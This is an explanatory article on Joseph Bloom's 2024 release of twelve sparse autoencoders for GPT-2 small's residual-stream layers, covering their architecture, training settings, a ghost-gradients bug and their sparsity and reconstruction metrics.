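# The 2024 Bloom release of sparse autoencoders for all twelve GPT-2 small residual-stream layers

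## What are these dictionaries, and what do they take apart?

The Bloom release is a set of twelve sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector of numbers from inside a larger network and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few entries from a long, fixed dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, train SAEs hoping that each dictionary entry will stand for something a person can name, since the raw numbers mostly don't. Joseph Bloom published the set in February 2024 with the post *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and software libraries list the set as gpt2-small-res-jb.

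### GPT-2 small and its residual stream

GPT-2 small predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It has 124 million parameters and twelve layers, also called blocks. For each token in the text, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. This vector starts as the sum of two others, one looked up in a table of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and one in a table of the 1,024 possible positions. The model learned both tables during training, so it doesn't compute the position vectors from a general rule.

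Each block then reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to it. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step works on each token alone. After the last block, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Blocks pass information to each other only through these vectors, so anything about the text that block 8 can use must be in them. This is roughly why Bloom chose to study the residual stream. It holds the sum of everything the earlier blocks have added, and dictionaries at every depth might show how later features arise from earlier ones.

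GPT-2 small is tiny and not very good by the standards of 2026. Bloom conceded as much in 2024 but chose it as a "prototypical object of study", and it helps that so much is already known about it. For instance, *indirect object identification* is the task of finishing a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John handed the keys to" with the right name. When *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examined the model's mistakes on this task, earlier research had already traced the attention heads that carry the name forward to the later layers, which gave a reason to start at layer 8. Other groups also keep returning to the model. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, has a *GPT2-Small* page that lists sets of dictionaries from OpenAI and Apollo Research beside Bloom's, and its newest entries are dated November 2026.

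### More features than numbers

Reading the 768 numbers one by one would probably miss much of what the model tracks. If each number represented a single property of the text, the model could track only 768 properties, which seems far too few for something that handles names, topics, grammar, punctuation and code. A property could instead correspond to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all 768 numbers. Only 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but an enormous number can be nearly perpendicular.

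Two random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a dot product of typical size 1/√768, or about 0.036. Suppose k features are active at strength 1, each along its own random direction, and we test for another feature by taking the dot product with its direction. The active features add an error of typical size √(k/768) to the result. With 50 active, the error is about 0.26, small enough to tell a feature at strength 1 from an absent one most of the time. With 24,576 active, it is about 5.7, which is too large for the test to be useful. So a model could store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active on any one token. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It is a hypothesis that GPT-2 small uses superposition, and the case for using an SAE on the model depends heavily on that hypothesis.

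### How an SAE lists them

An SAE is one way of doing sparse dictionary learning, which *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* describes as approximating each input vector by a linear combination of relatively few elements. It works in two steps. Write x for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

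The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a list of 768 numbers that Bloom set at the start of training to a kind of centre of the activations. It then takes the dot product of the centred vector with each of the 24,576 rows of the matrix W_enc. Each row is a direction in the 768-dimensional space and corresponds to one latent. Adding b_enc shifts each dot product. A downward shift pushes weak matches below zero, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The output, z, is a list of 24,576 activations, nearly all zero.

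The decoder turns this list back into 768 numbers. Column i of W_dec is the decoder direction of latent i, written d_i, so the second equation is x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where only the active latents contribute. According to Bloom's model card, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, the encoder and decoder weights are untied, but both steps use the same b_dec. The direction used to detect a latent can therefore differ from the direction the latent adds. This helps when two decoder directions overlap, because the encoder direction for one latent can point further away from the other, so that the latent doesn't activate when only the other should. The training loss penalises the gap between x and x̂ and also the total activation in z, and this second penalty keeps most latents inactive.

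A toy example shows the steps, using vectors of two numbers instead of 768. The SAE has four latents, with decoder directions (1, 0) for "sport", (0, 1) for "plural noun", (−1, 0) for "law" and (0, −1) for "inside quotation marks". The encoder uses the same directions, b_dec is (2, 3), and every entry of b_enc is −0.5. The input vector is x = (5, 1).

- Subtracting b_dec leaves (3, −2).
- The four dot products are 3, −2, −3 and 2.
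- After the shift of −0.5 they are 2.5, −2.5, −3.5 and 1.5, and ReLU leaves z = (2.5, 0, 0, 1.5).
- The decoder computes (2, 3) + 2.5 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, −1) = (4.5, 1.5).

The SAE has rewritten (5, 1) as "sport" at 2.5 and "inside quotation marks" at 1.5, with an error of (0.5, −0.5). Four features fit into two dimensions here because "sport" and "law" share an axis, pointing in opposite directions. This works as long as the two are not active together. In a text about a lawsuit over a football match, with both features at equal strength, they would cancel. The vector would then be the same as if neither were present, so no dictionary could recover them from it alone.

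Real latents don't come with names, so their labels are guesses, based mostly on the passages where a latent fires hardest. Bloom warned readers that those passages can be very misleading. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled latent 11607 of the layer-11 dictionary as being about sports statistics, particularly the earned run average in baseball, and GPT-4o mini gave it a similar label. The release post's examples include a layer-2 latent that fires on the letter "c" when the tokenizer has split it off the front of a word, and a layer-5 latent that fires on short stretches of thanks or apology.

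### What Bloom released

The release holds one SAE for each of twelve points in the model. Each SAE has 24,576 latents, 32 times the width of the residual stream, for a total of 294,912. Because Bloom trained each dictionary separately, latent 500 at layer 6 is unrelated to latent 500 at layer 7, and a feature that persists through several layers may well have an entry in each of their dictionaries. The total is therefore not a count of distinct features. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* starts from the problem that separate dictionaries make it hard to follow information the residual stream is thought to preserve from layer to layer. Bloom also noticed the redundancy and suggested finding the duplicates between neighbouring layers as a project for newcomers.

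The size of each SAE follows from the equations:

| Part | Numbers |
|---|---|
| W_enc (24,576 × 768) | 18,874,368 |
| W_dec (768 × 24,576) | 18,874,368 |
| b_enc | 24,576 |
| b_dec | 768 |
| One SAE | 37,774,080 |
| Twelve SAEs | 453,288,960 |

At four bytes per number, one SAE should take up about 151 megabytes, which matches the size of the weights file in *GPT2-Small-SAEs-Reformatted*, the repackaged copy that Bloom later uploaded under the MIT licence. A much smaller file beside it has room for one number per latent, and Bloom has explained that the repository stores how often each latent fires. The twelve SAEs together have more than three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, so the release does not compress the model. It can save a reader effort on each token, because only the few active latents need to be examined.

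### Which layer is which

The layer numbers are easy to misread. Bloom took the activations at resid_pre, the residual stream as it enters a block, and the blocks are numbered from zero. Layer 0 is therefore the sum of the token and position vectors before any block has run, and it does not depend on the surrounding text. Bloom cut the training text into sequences of 128 tokens, so the layer-0 dictionary was trained on at most 50,257 × 128 different vectors, about 6.4 million. From layer 1 on, each vector also depends on the earlier text. Layer k is the output of block k − 1, so the "layer 8" dictionary describes the residual stream after eight blocks (0 to 7).

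Other groups count differently. OpenAI's SAEs for the same model sit at resid_post, the residual stream as it leaves a block. The one that Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai* files under layer 0 therefore belongs at the point that Bloom calls layer 1. The trap can catch a reader of careful work. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares its own dictionaries with Bloom's at layer 7 and with an OpenAI one at layer 8, and it gives the exact hook points, the software names for places in the model. Anyone who skips those names will take the two comparisons to be one block apart, when in fact two blocks lie between them. Bloom's own summary mentions "the 9th SAE" where the table shows the one at layer 9, which is the tenth. And when an early user could not reproduce the loss figures in the post, Bloom at first suspected the figures themselves, but after running the evaluation again thought it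 most likely that the user had taken activations from the wrong place. (The cause turned out to be something else.)

The twelve dictionaries cover the input to each of the twelve blocks but not the output of the last block, from which the model makes its prediction. The public log of Bloom's training runs, *Jbloom's workspace*, shows a thirteenth finished run at that point, blocks.11.hook_resid_post, with half the sparsity penalty of the other runs. The post and the model card both describe twelve SAEs, so this run is not part of the release as Bloom described it. A dictionary for the final output under Bloom's name would come from this extra run, and its figures are not directly comparable with those of the other twelve because the penalty is different.

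### How to score a dictionary

*L0* is the average number of latents active on a token. In the toy case, two latents were active. A low L0 leaves a reader fewer latents to examine, and Bloom treated low L0 as a reasonable proxy for interpretability, though nobody knows what the right L0 is.

*Variance explained* measures how much of the variation in the vectors the reconstruction preserves. It is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction's squared error to the vectors' squared distance from their average, with both summed over many tokens. If the average in the toy case were (2, 3), its squared distance from the vector (5, 1) would be 13. The squared error was 0.5, so the SAE would have explained about 96 per cent of the variance.

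*Substitution loss* measures how well GPT-2 small still predicts text when x̂ replaces the vector at every token in one layer and the remaining blocks run on the result. The score is cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Bloom gave the unmodified model's loss as about 3.3, which is the loss of a guess among 27 equally likely tokens (e^3.3 ≈ 27). This is the most demanding of the three measures because even a small error in x̂ can raise the loss if it falls on a direction that later blocks depend on.

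Researchers sometimes convert this loss into a score on which the intact model gets 1 and a model with its activations deleted gets 0. *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the training report that accompanies the post, cautions that this score makes residual-stream SAEs look better than they are. Suppose, for example, that an SAE raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.6. Deleting the whole residual stream removes almost all the information the model uses to predict, so the loss might rise to 10.8, about that of blind guessing, and the SAE would score 0.96. If the SAE instead covered one feed-forward step, and deleting that step raised the loss only to 3.8, the same increase from 3.3 to 3.6 would score 0.4. The raw loss is therefore the better figure to use for the Bloom release.

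### Where the release came from, and the comparison with sequencing

Bloom made the dictionaries while in the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS), a mentorship scheme for people entering AI safety research. Interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy mentored Bloom, and Manifund's regranting programme, donors and Lightspeed Grants funded the work. Bloom called the post "fairly informal" and said that the dictionaries had not yet been extensively analysed.

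Bloom, a former computational biologist, compared SAEs to DNA and mRNA sequencing. Much of modern biology relies on databases that connect genes and their products to things people care about, such as cancer. Knowing a genome is not enough to cure a disease, but Bloom argued that some treatments, including immune therapies for cancer, would never have been found without that level of detail. Similarly, people might be able to address some forms of AI misalignment only if they can see inside the model.

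Bloom pointed out that the analogy also sets a harsh standard. If a sequenced gene didn't work when put back into a bacterium, a biologist would doubt the sequencer. Substitution loss is the equivalent test for an SAE. Just as one or two wrong letters can ruin a gene, a reconstruction that is nearly right might still do serious damage. The analogy has a more basic weakness, because DNA has a definite sequence to find, while the idea that the residual stream has a definite list of sparse features is still a hypothesis. Bloom raised this worry too, asking how anyone would know if some of the model's features were active most of the time or did not fit a sparse dictionary at all.

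Biologists also sequence the same sample many times. In the comments under the post, Bloom proposed an equivalent for SAEs, which was to train many on the same model and check that they find much the same features. The release alone doesn't allow this check, because it has only one training run per layer and, according to the log, every run used the same random seed, 42.

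## How were they trained, and which choices mattered?

Bloom trained all twelve SAEs with the same settings. Only the layer that supplied the activations changed from run to run. The public log kept under the username jbloom records every setting, and these are the main ones:

| Setting | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText | Supplies the activations |
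| Sequence length | 128 tokens | Keeps the cost of running GPT-2 down |
| Buffer | About 500,000 vectors, refilled at half use | Mixes tokens from many texts |
| Batch | 4,096 vectors per update | Averages out noise |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00008 | Trades accuracy against sparsity |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | Sets the size of each update |
| Warmup | 5,000 updates | Keeps latents alive early on |
| Start of b_dec | Geometric median | Removes the offset that all vectors share |
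| Ghost gradients | After 5,000 silent updates | Should revive dead latents |

### From web text to batches

To produce activations for training the SAEs, the code ran GPT-2 small on 128-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and recorded the 768-number vector at each token. The 300 million tokens make about 2.3 million sequences, enough for some 73,000 updates. OpenWebText contains far more text than that, so Bloom never had to train on the same activation twice and was not worried about overfitting. Layer 0 is a partial exception because it has only about 6.4 million possible vectors, each of which must have appeared more than 46 times on average.

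Bloom trained the autoencoders on sequences of 128 tokens to save money, although GPT-2 small can process 1,024 tokens at once. The early documentation of *SAE Lens*, the library that grew out of Bloom's training code, says that longer sequences seem better in theory but that 128 is cheaper. Training on short sequences made the autoencoders less accurate on longer texts.

Neighbouring tokens in a text have related vectors, so an update on a batch from a single article about tennis would fit the SAE to tennis. To avoid this, Bloom used a method of Nanda's, in which a buffer holds vectors from many texts in random order. Whenever training has used half of them, the code refills and reshuffles the buffer. The settings imply a buffer of 524,288 vectors, from 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens each, so a batch of 4,096 vectors averages about one vector per sequence.

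(The log also has an entry for tokens per buffer, and it reads 67,108,864. At four bytes per number, that many vectors would need about 206 gigabytes. The entry is the product of 128, 128 and 4,096, so the code seems to have multiplied by the size of a training batch where it should have used the 32 sequences. Bloom's own figure of about 500,000 is the right one.)

### Where the biases and the learning rate start

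The vectors at a given layer share a nonzero offset. An SAE that has to reconstruct this offset from its latents will probably end up with some latents that fire on almost every token. These dense latents improve reconstruction a great deal but seem to mean nothing to a reader. They had already made the metrics from some of Bloom's earlier runs look misleadingly good.

The bias b_dec can represent the offset instead, if its initial value is suitable. On Anthropic's advice, Bloom initialised it to the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean minimises the total squared distance, so a few extreme vectors affect it much more. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 3 for the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, while their mean is 20.

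Bloom checked some finished SAEs against a sample of about 250,000 activations and found that b_dec was closer to the geometric median than to the mean. This is weak evidence for starting b_dec at the median if those SAEs had also started there, since b_dec may have moved little during training. Bloom thought the mean was possibly just as good, and the settings of a later experiment, also logged by jbloom, have b_dec starting at the mean. So the choice between median and mean probably mattered less than having some sensible centre.

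The learning rate rose over the first 5,000 updates, about 20 million tokens, and then stayed at 0.0004. Conmy had found that this warmup kept some latents from dying early in training. Ghost gradients could not have prevented those early deaths, because they apply only to latents that have not fired for 5,000 updates, and by then the warmup is over. Before Bloom adopted ghost gradients, warmup had made a fairly large difference to how often latents fired, but Bloom did not test the two separately.

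### Three hours instead of twenty

A week before the release, Bloom needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on 1 billion tokens. The twelve released SAEs took about 3 hours each and reached similar L0, variance explained and substitution loss. According to the log, training times ranged from 2 hours 27 minutes to 3 hours 39 minutes and totaled about 35.5 hours. Bloom estimated that the 20-hour run might cost $10 on an A6000 graphics card. At that rate, training all twelve would have cost about $18.

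The new SAEs' smaller size and fewer training tokens account for the whole reduction in training time, from 20 hours to 3. The work of training an SAE grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, according to the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The new SAEs had half the latents and three tenths of the tokens, so they needed 15 per cent of the work. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom instead credited the improvement to ghost gradients, warmup and the geometric median.

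The other changes could still have mattered by making these cuts practical. Bloom argued that a dictionary with few dead latents can be smaller, and that a training run can be shorter if it isn't interrupted to revive them. This is reasonable, but Bloom changed everything at once, so comparing the old run with the new ones cannot show which changes mattered.

### One penalty for twelve layers

During training, the SAE tries to lower the sum

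loss = error + 0.00008 × (z₁ + z₂ + …) + ghost term.

The sum in the middle is the L1 norm of the latents' activations. Bloom wanted to keep L0, the number of active latents, low. But that count does not change when a weight moves slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training, whereas the L1 norm falls smoothly as activations shrink. Anthropic's 2023 design, which Bloom followed, also fixes each decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every decoder direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

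Using the same L1 coefficient for every layer may not penalize them all equally, because the vectors get longer with depth. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* found the same pattern in its own source model. If one layer's vectors were exactly like another's but α times as long, the SAE could reconstruct them equally well with biases and activations α times as large, which would make the L1 penalty α times as large too. Whether the penalty then matters more or less depends on how the error term grows.

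| Error term | Error grows by | Penalty grows by | Pressure for sparsity when vectors are longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | α² | α | Weaker |
| Squared error ÷ variance | 1 | α | Stronger |
| Squared error ÷ centred length | α | α | Unchanged |

We can check this with the toy SAE from earlier, which had a squared error of 0.5, a total activation of 4 and a centred vector of length √13, or about 3.61. Doubling everything, including the biases, raises the squared error to 2 and the total activation to 8. The error divided by the squared length stays at 0.038, but the error divided by the length doubles from 0.14 to 0.28, as the penalty does.

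The training code divides the squared error by the length of the centred vector, calculated as the square root of its summed squares, so the relative weight of the sparsity penalty doesn't depend on vector length. Georg Lang, however, told Bloom that the squared error grows quadratically with vector length while the penalty grows linearly, so the runs pushed less hard for sparsity in later layers, where the vectors are longer. Bloom added this to the post as an explanation for why more latents are active in those layers. Sam Marks, who maintains another SAE library, understood the code to divide the error by the variance, and pointed out that the penalty would then weigh more in later layers. Marks preferred to leave the error unsquared, so that both terms grow in proportion to vector length. A third reader quoted the line of code and asked why it took a square root.

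Readers can test these accounts against the logged losses because Bloom also published the variance explained. If the code divided the error by the variance, the logged error should be the same multiple of the unexplained share of the variance at every layer.

| Layer | Logged error | Unexplained share | Logged error ÷ unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00115 | 0.0163 | 0.071 |
| 6 | 0.00633 | 0.0610 | 0.104 |
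| 11 | 0.01920 | 0.0670 | 0.287 |

The ratio quadruples from layer 1 to layer 11, so the code did not divide by the variance.

Plain squared error also fits the log poorly, for a different reason. Marks noticed that Bloom's code averages the error over the 768 numbers rather than summing it, so the ratio has to be multiplied by 768. At layer 11 this gives 220. If the error were a plain squared error, 220 would be the typical squared length of a centred vector, which implies a length of about 15. But the total activation logged at that layer is 270, spread over about 59 latents. If their directions are roughly perpendicular, their sum has a length of at least 270/√59, or about 35. The length could be only 15 if the latents largely cancelled one another, but the penalty discourages such waste. The same mismatch appears at every layer from 1 to 11.

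If the code divided by the centred length, then 220 is that length. This fits, since 59 latents with a total activation of 270 can add up to a vector of any length from about 35 to 270. The fit is rougher in the early layers. At layer 1 the implied length is 54, but the latents can add up to at most 41, perhaps because all these figures are averages over tokens whose vectors differ greatly in length. Still, the quoted code and the logs agree, so it's fairly safe to say that Bloom's coefficient was neutral.

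Lang's explanation for the rise in L0 therefore does not hold for this release. It was already doubtful, because a weaker penalty should have improved reconstruction in later layers, and Bloom noticed that it got worse. The rise more likely comes from differences in the activations. Later layers may have more features active at once, or 24,576 latents may cover those layers less well.

### How strong the penalty was

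The coefficient of 0.00008 is small mostly because the error is averaged over 768 numbers. If the error were summed instead, the equivalent coefficient would be 768 times as large, about 0.061. Anthropic's April recipe first rescales the activations so that their average length is √768, about 27.7, and then takes 5 as a reasonable default. On that scale, Bloom's coefficient is roughly 0.061 × 27.7, or 1.7, if we ignore the difference between centred and ordinary length. The current tutorial of Bloom's library, *training saes*, also uses 5, so Bloom's penalty was about a third of what later became usual.

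Even a light L1 penalty does some damage. It makes active latents weaker than they should be, an effect known as shrinkage. Take one latent that should have strength s, in a vector with centred length n. The SAE picks the activation z that minimises

(s − z)²/n + 0.061z,

and setting the slope to zero gives z = s − 0.031n. Each active latent falls short by about 3 per cent of the vector's length, and a feature weaker than that is not worth activating at all. (The toy SAE had the same fault. Its whole error came from the shift of −0.5.)

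If the active latents had perpendicular directions, we could add up these shortfalls. They would leave about 5.6 per cent of the variance unexplained at layer 11, where 59 latents are active, and 1.4 per cent at layer 1, where about 15 are. Bloom measured 6.7 and 1.6 per cent. I would not put much weight on how closely these match, because real decoder directions overlap and an encoder can make up for some of the shrinkage.

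 But the penalty itself probably caused a good part of the error.

### Why latents die

For each latent i, the encoder passes ReLU a pre-activation p_i = w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i, where w_i is the latent's encoder direction and b_i is its shift. Training adjusts each weight using the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. When p_i is negative, ReLU outputs zero, and a small change in w_i or b_i leaves the output at zero, so the slope for both is zero. The slope for the decoder direction d_i is also zero, because the reconstruction multiplies d_i by that output. If p_i is negative on every token, the latent is dead, and training can no longer improve its encoder or decoder direction.

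The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) attributes dead latents to the L1 penalty, which can make a latent inactive before it has learned a useful direction. The penalty always pushes activations down, and nothing pushes them back up if the latent isn't useful. A lighter penalty produces fewer dead latents but more that are dense, and Bloom described avoiding both at once as "a bit of an art form".

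Before January 2024, Bloom dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means stopping training at intervals to give them new weights. Bloom resampled three times during the 20-hour run. The losses rose sharply each time, and Bloom had to wait for them to settle before resampling again or ending the run. When many latents were dead, resampling was a little like restarting training.

### Ghost gradients

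The January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* offered an alternative that runs at every training update. The code runs the dead latents a second time, as if they had fired, and compares their output with the SAE's reconstruction error, r = x − x̂. The steps are as follows.

1. For each dead latent, compute exp(p_i) in place of ReLU(p_i).
2. Add up the decoder directions with these values as weights, which gives g = Σ exp(p_i) d_i.
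3. Multiply g by a factor γ that makes it half as long as r.
4. Compute the ghost loss ‖γg − r‖².
5. Rescale the ghost loss to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the total.

The code treats both scale factors as constants when it computes gradients. The exponential is used because its value and gradient are always positive, so a signal can reach a latent's encoder however negative its pre-activation p_i is. At p_i = −2, for example, both equal 0.135. Because γg is shorter than r, the ghost loss tends to fall as the dead latents' exponential activations grow, so training tends to raise p_i.

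This tends to happen, but not always. For a single dead latent, the slope is a positive multiple of ½ − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the decoder direction d_i and the error r. The encoder gets an upward push only if this angle is below 60 degrees, and random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart. So the decoder direction probably has to turn towards the error first.

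*A note on ghost grads* reports that a couple of independent implementations of ghost grads mistakenly added b_dec to the dead latents' output, although the main reconstruction already includes it.

Bloom's version counted a latent as dead after 5,000 updates without firing, or about 20 million tokens, compared with Anthropic's threshold of 2 million. In *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom also mentioned "very strange oscillations" in the training curves but saw no effect on quality. The rescaling might contribute to the oscillations, because it makes the ghost loss as large as the whole reconstruction error whether one latent is dead or thousands are. The total loss can therefore jump when the last dead latent fires.

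The final log entries have a jump of this kind. In eleven of the twelve runs, the ghost loss exactly equals the reconstruction error, which means that at least one latent still counted as dead. These runs include several later layers for which Bloom reported 100 per cent of latents alive, presumably after rounding. At layer 10 the ghost loss is zero, so the total loss of 0.035 is lower than layer 9's 0.041. Without the ghost term, layer 9's loss is only 0.028, so layer 10 did worse.

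### The misplaced ReLU

Within a day of the release, someone told Bloom that the ghost gradients code mistakenly computed exp(ReLU(p_i)) instead of exp(p_i). This mistake removes the part of the method that revives latents.

| Pre-activation p_i | exp(p_i): value, slope | exp(ReLU(p_i)): value, slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007, 0.007 | 1, 0 |
| −2 | 0.135, 0.135 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.65, 1.65 | 1.65, 1.65 |

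For any negative pre-activation p_i, ReLU gives zero and exp(0) is 1, so a dead latent's activation in the ghost loss is exactly 1 on every token. Small changes in p_i don't change that value, so the encoder weights w_i and bias b_i get no gradient from the ghost loss. They got none from the ordinary loss either, so the encoder of a dead latent did not change.

The decoder still moved, because the slope of the ghost loss with respect to d_i is 2γ(γg − r) times the pretend activation, which was now 1. Each update therefore pulled d_i towards the part of the error that γg had missed. Every dead latent had the same pretend activation, so all of them received the same pull. Because g no longer depended on the token, it could match only what the errors on different tokens had in common. The bug thus gave the dead latents similar new decoder directions but did not help them fire, because firing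 depends on the encoder.

A few dead latents could still have revived. A latent that counts as dead may still fire on a rare token, where its pre-activation is positive and the buggy formula gives the same result as the correct one. Training also keeps changing b_dec, which affects every pre-activation, and this could push a latent above zero by accident. Neither route would revive latents steadily, which is what Bloom thought was happening.

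### How the dictionaries turned out well anyway

Bloom had expected ghost gradients to explain why so few latents were dead, so the bug made the good results puzzling. After running ablations, which change one part of the recipe at a time, Bloom concluded that the smaller dictionary explained much of the result. Bloom had cut the number of latents around the time ghost gradients seemed to start working, which hid the bug. The later layers have few dead latents because a smaller dictionary has fewer surplus latents. The ablations also showed that a correct implementation reduces dead latents further, and Bloom promised to fix the library. Bloom gave no figures for the ablations, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

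About a fifth of the latents at layer 0 are dead, against almost none from layer 6 on. All twelve dictionaries are the same size, so size can't fully explain the dead latents. The number that stay active must depend on how much there is to represent. Layer 0 contains only token and position vectors, and 24,576 latents may well be more than are needed to represent them.

Bloom did not retrain the dictionaries before they came into wide use, and the correction left some of the original claims in place. Further down, the post still says that the proportion of dead latents is far lower than anyone could get without ghost gradients. The model card by jbloom still lists ghost gradients as the method for avoiding dead latents and does not mention the bug. A paper that repeats the model card will therefore describe the recipe Bloom intended, which differs slightly from the one that produced the weights.

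The bug has a limited effect on the dictionaries' usefulness. It affected only latents that had been silent for at least 20 million tokens, and those contribute nothing to a reconstruction. The live latents learned from the ordinary reconstruction error and the L1 penalty, which the bug did not change. The main harm is in the early layers, where training without the bug might have put some of the dead latents to use.

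### What became of ghost gradients

Anthropic soon became less confident in ghost gradients. In January 2024, its researchers reported that the method left very few dead latents, often none, and gave results at least as good as resampling. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug in its own implementation, which had treated every latent as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients were still a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones in early experiments, and the team said it did not really understand when or why they help. Another group that replicated the method found it did worse than resampling.

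The March 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reported that other changes and bug fixes had made several of the team's earlier improvements unnecessary. Anthropic's April recipe uses neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training without them. It raises the L1 coefficient from zero over the first 5 per cent of the run, so that latents can learn useful directions before the full penalty applies. It also drops the geometric median and starts both biases at zero.

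Bloom's library, *SAE Lens*, also moved away from ghost gradients. Its early documentation advised users to always turn them on. A later version of its tutorial, *training saes*, turns them off with the comment "we don't use ghost grads anymore" and warms up the L1 coefficient instead. The idea survived in the method that OpenAI's Gao and colleagues used against dead latents, which Anthropic later described as a variant of ghost gradients.

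## How sparse are the codes, and how much do they reconstruct?

Depending on the layer, the autoencoders in the Bloom release use an average of 12 to 71 active latents per token (L0) and recover between 91 and 99 per cent of the variance. The figures below are from Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, with three conversions added: L0 as a share of the 24,576 latents, the percentage of live latents as a count of dead ones, and the loss as perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and equals the number of tokens among which a uniform random guess would have the same loss.

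| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Share of dictionary | Live latents | Dead latents | Substitution loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 0.050% | 80.0% | 4,915 | 3.32 | 27.7 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 0.060% | 83.4% | 4,080 | 3.33 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 0.076% | 80.0% | 4,915 | 3.37 | 29.1 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 0.105% | 86.3% | 3,367 | 3.48 | 32.5 |
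| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 0.135% | 97.7% | 565 | 3.44 | 31.2 |
| 5 | 94.90% | 43.61 | 0.177% | 99.7% | 74 | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 0.202% | 100% | about 0 | 3.44 | 31.2 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 57.29 | 0.233% | 100% | about 0 | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 92.57% | 65.47 | 0.266% | 100% | about 0 | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 0.289% | 100% | about 0 | 3.45 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 91.12% | 53.79 | 0.219% | 100% | about 0 | 3.52 | 33.8 |
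| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 0.241% | 100% | about 0 | 3.57 | 35.5 |
| Intact model | | | | | | 3.3 | 27.1 |

### Active latents

L0 rises with each layer from 0 to 9, falls by 17 at layer 10 and rises slightly at layer 11. Its highest value is below 0.3 per cent of the dictionary size. All twelve dictionaries together have about 505 active latents per token, fewer than the 768 numbers in a single residual-stream vector.

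Bloom put the first layer's L0 at 5 in the summary at the top of the post, but at 12.24 in the table. The table is right, and Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) report a similar value of about 13 for the same layer in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. Bloom may have mistakenly taken the 5 from the neighbouring column, which lists a total activation of 4.58 for layer 0.

The dictionaries at layers 10 and 11 use fewer latents, but each active latent is stronger on average. Dividing the total activation by L0 gives a rough average strength for an active latent. This stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from layer 1 to layer 9, then jumps to 4.0 at layer 10 and 4.6 at layer 11.

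It's hard to say whether an L0 of 71 is too high. Bloom came to accept much higher values than had once seemed ideal, because the denser SAEs still looked interpretable in spot checks and had been useful for tracing circuits. A commenter who was working on a circuit with Nanda took an SAE with an L0 of 50, kept only the 10 strongest latents on each prompt and set the rest to zero. This did better on their task than an SAE trained to have an L0 of 10, and they also found it easier to interpret. A high L0 may therefore be less of a problem for interpretation than it seems, if the weaker latents can be ignored.

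### How often each latent fires

A latent's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. The firing rates of a dictionary's 24,576 latents add up to its L0, so the average rate is L0 divided by 24,576, or about 1 token in 2,000 at layer 0 and 1 in 346 at layer 9.

Very different dictionaries can have the same average L0. An average of 12 can come from 12 latents that fire on every token, from which a reader learns almost nothing about any particular token. It can also come from 12,000 latents that each fire on 1 token in 1,000, and these could be very informative.

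Bloom used a density histogram to tell such cases apart, and considered it one of the most important things to get right when choosing training settings. To draw one, we count how often each latent fires over a large sample of text, take the base-10 logarithm of each rate and plot how many latents fall at each value. A latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000 is at −3. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the code adds a tiny constant to every rate, and latents that never fired pile up in a spike at the far left. Bloom reads the plot like this:

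| Position | Firing rate | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above −2 | More than 1 in 100 | Dense, and probably hard to interpret |
| From −5 or −4 up to −3 | Up to 1 in 1,000 | Healthy |
| Spike at the far left | Never in the sample | Dead; a large spike means the L1 penalty is too strong |

A few dense latents are acceptable. For example, a latent might mark tokens that begin with a space, and those are very common.

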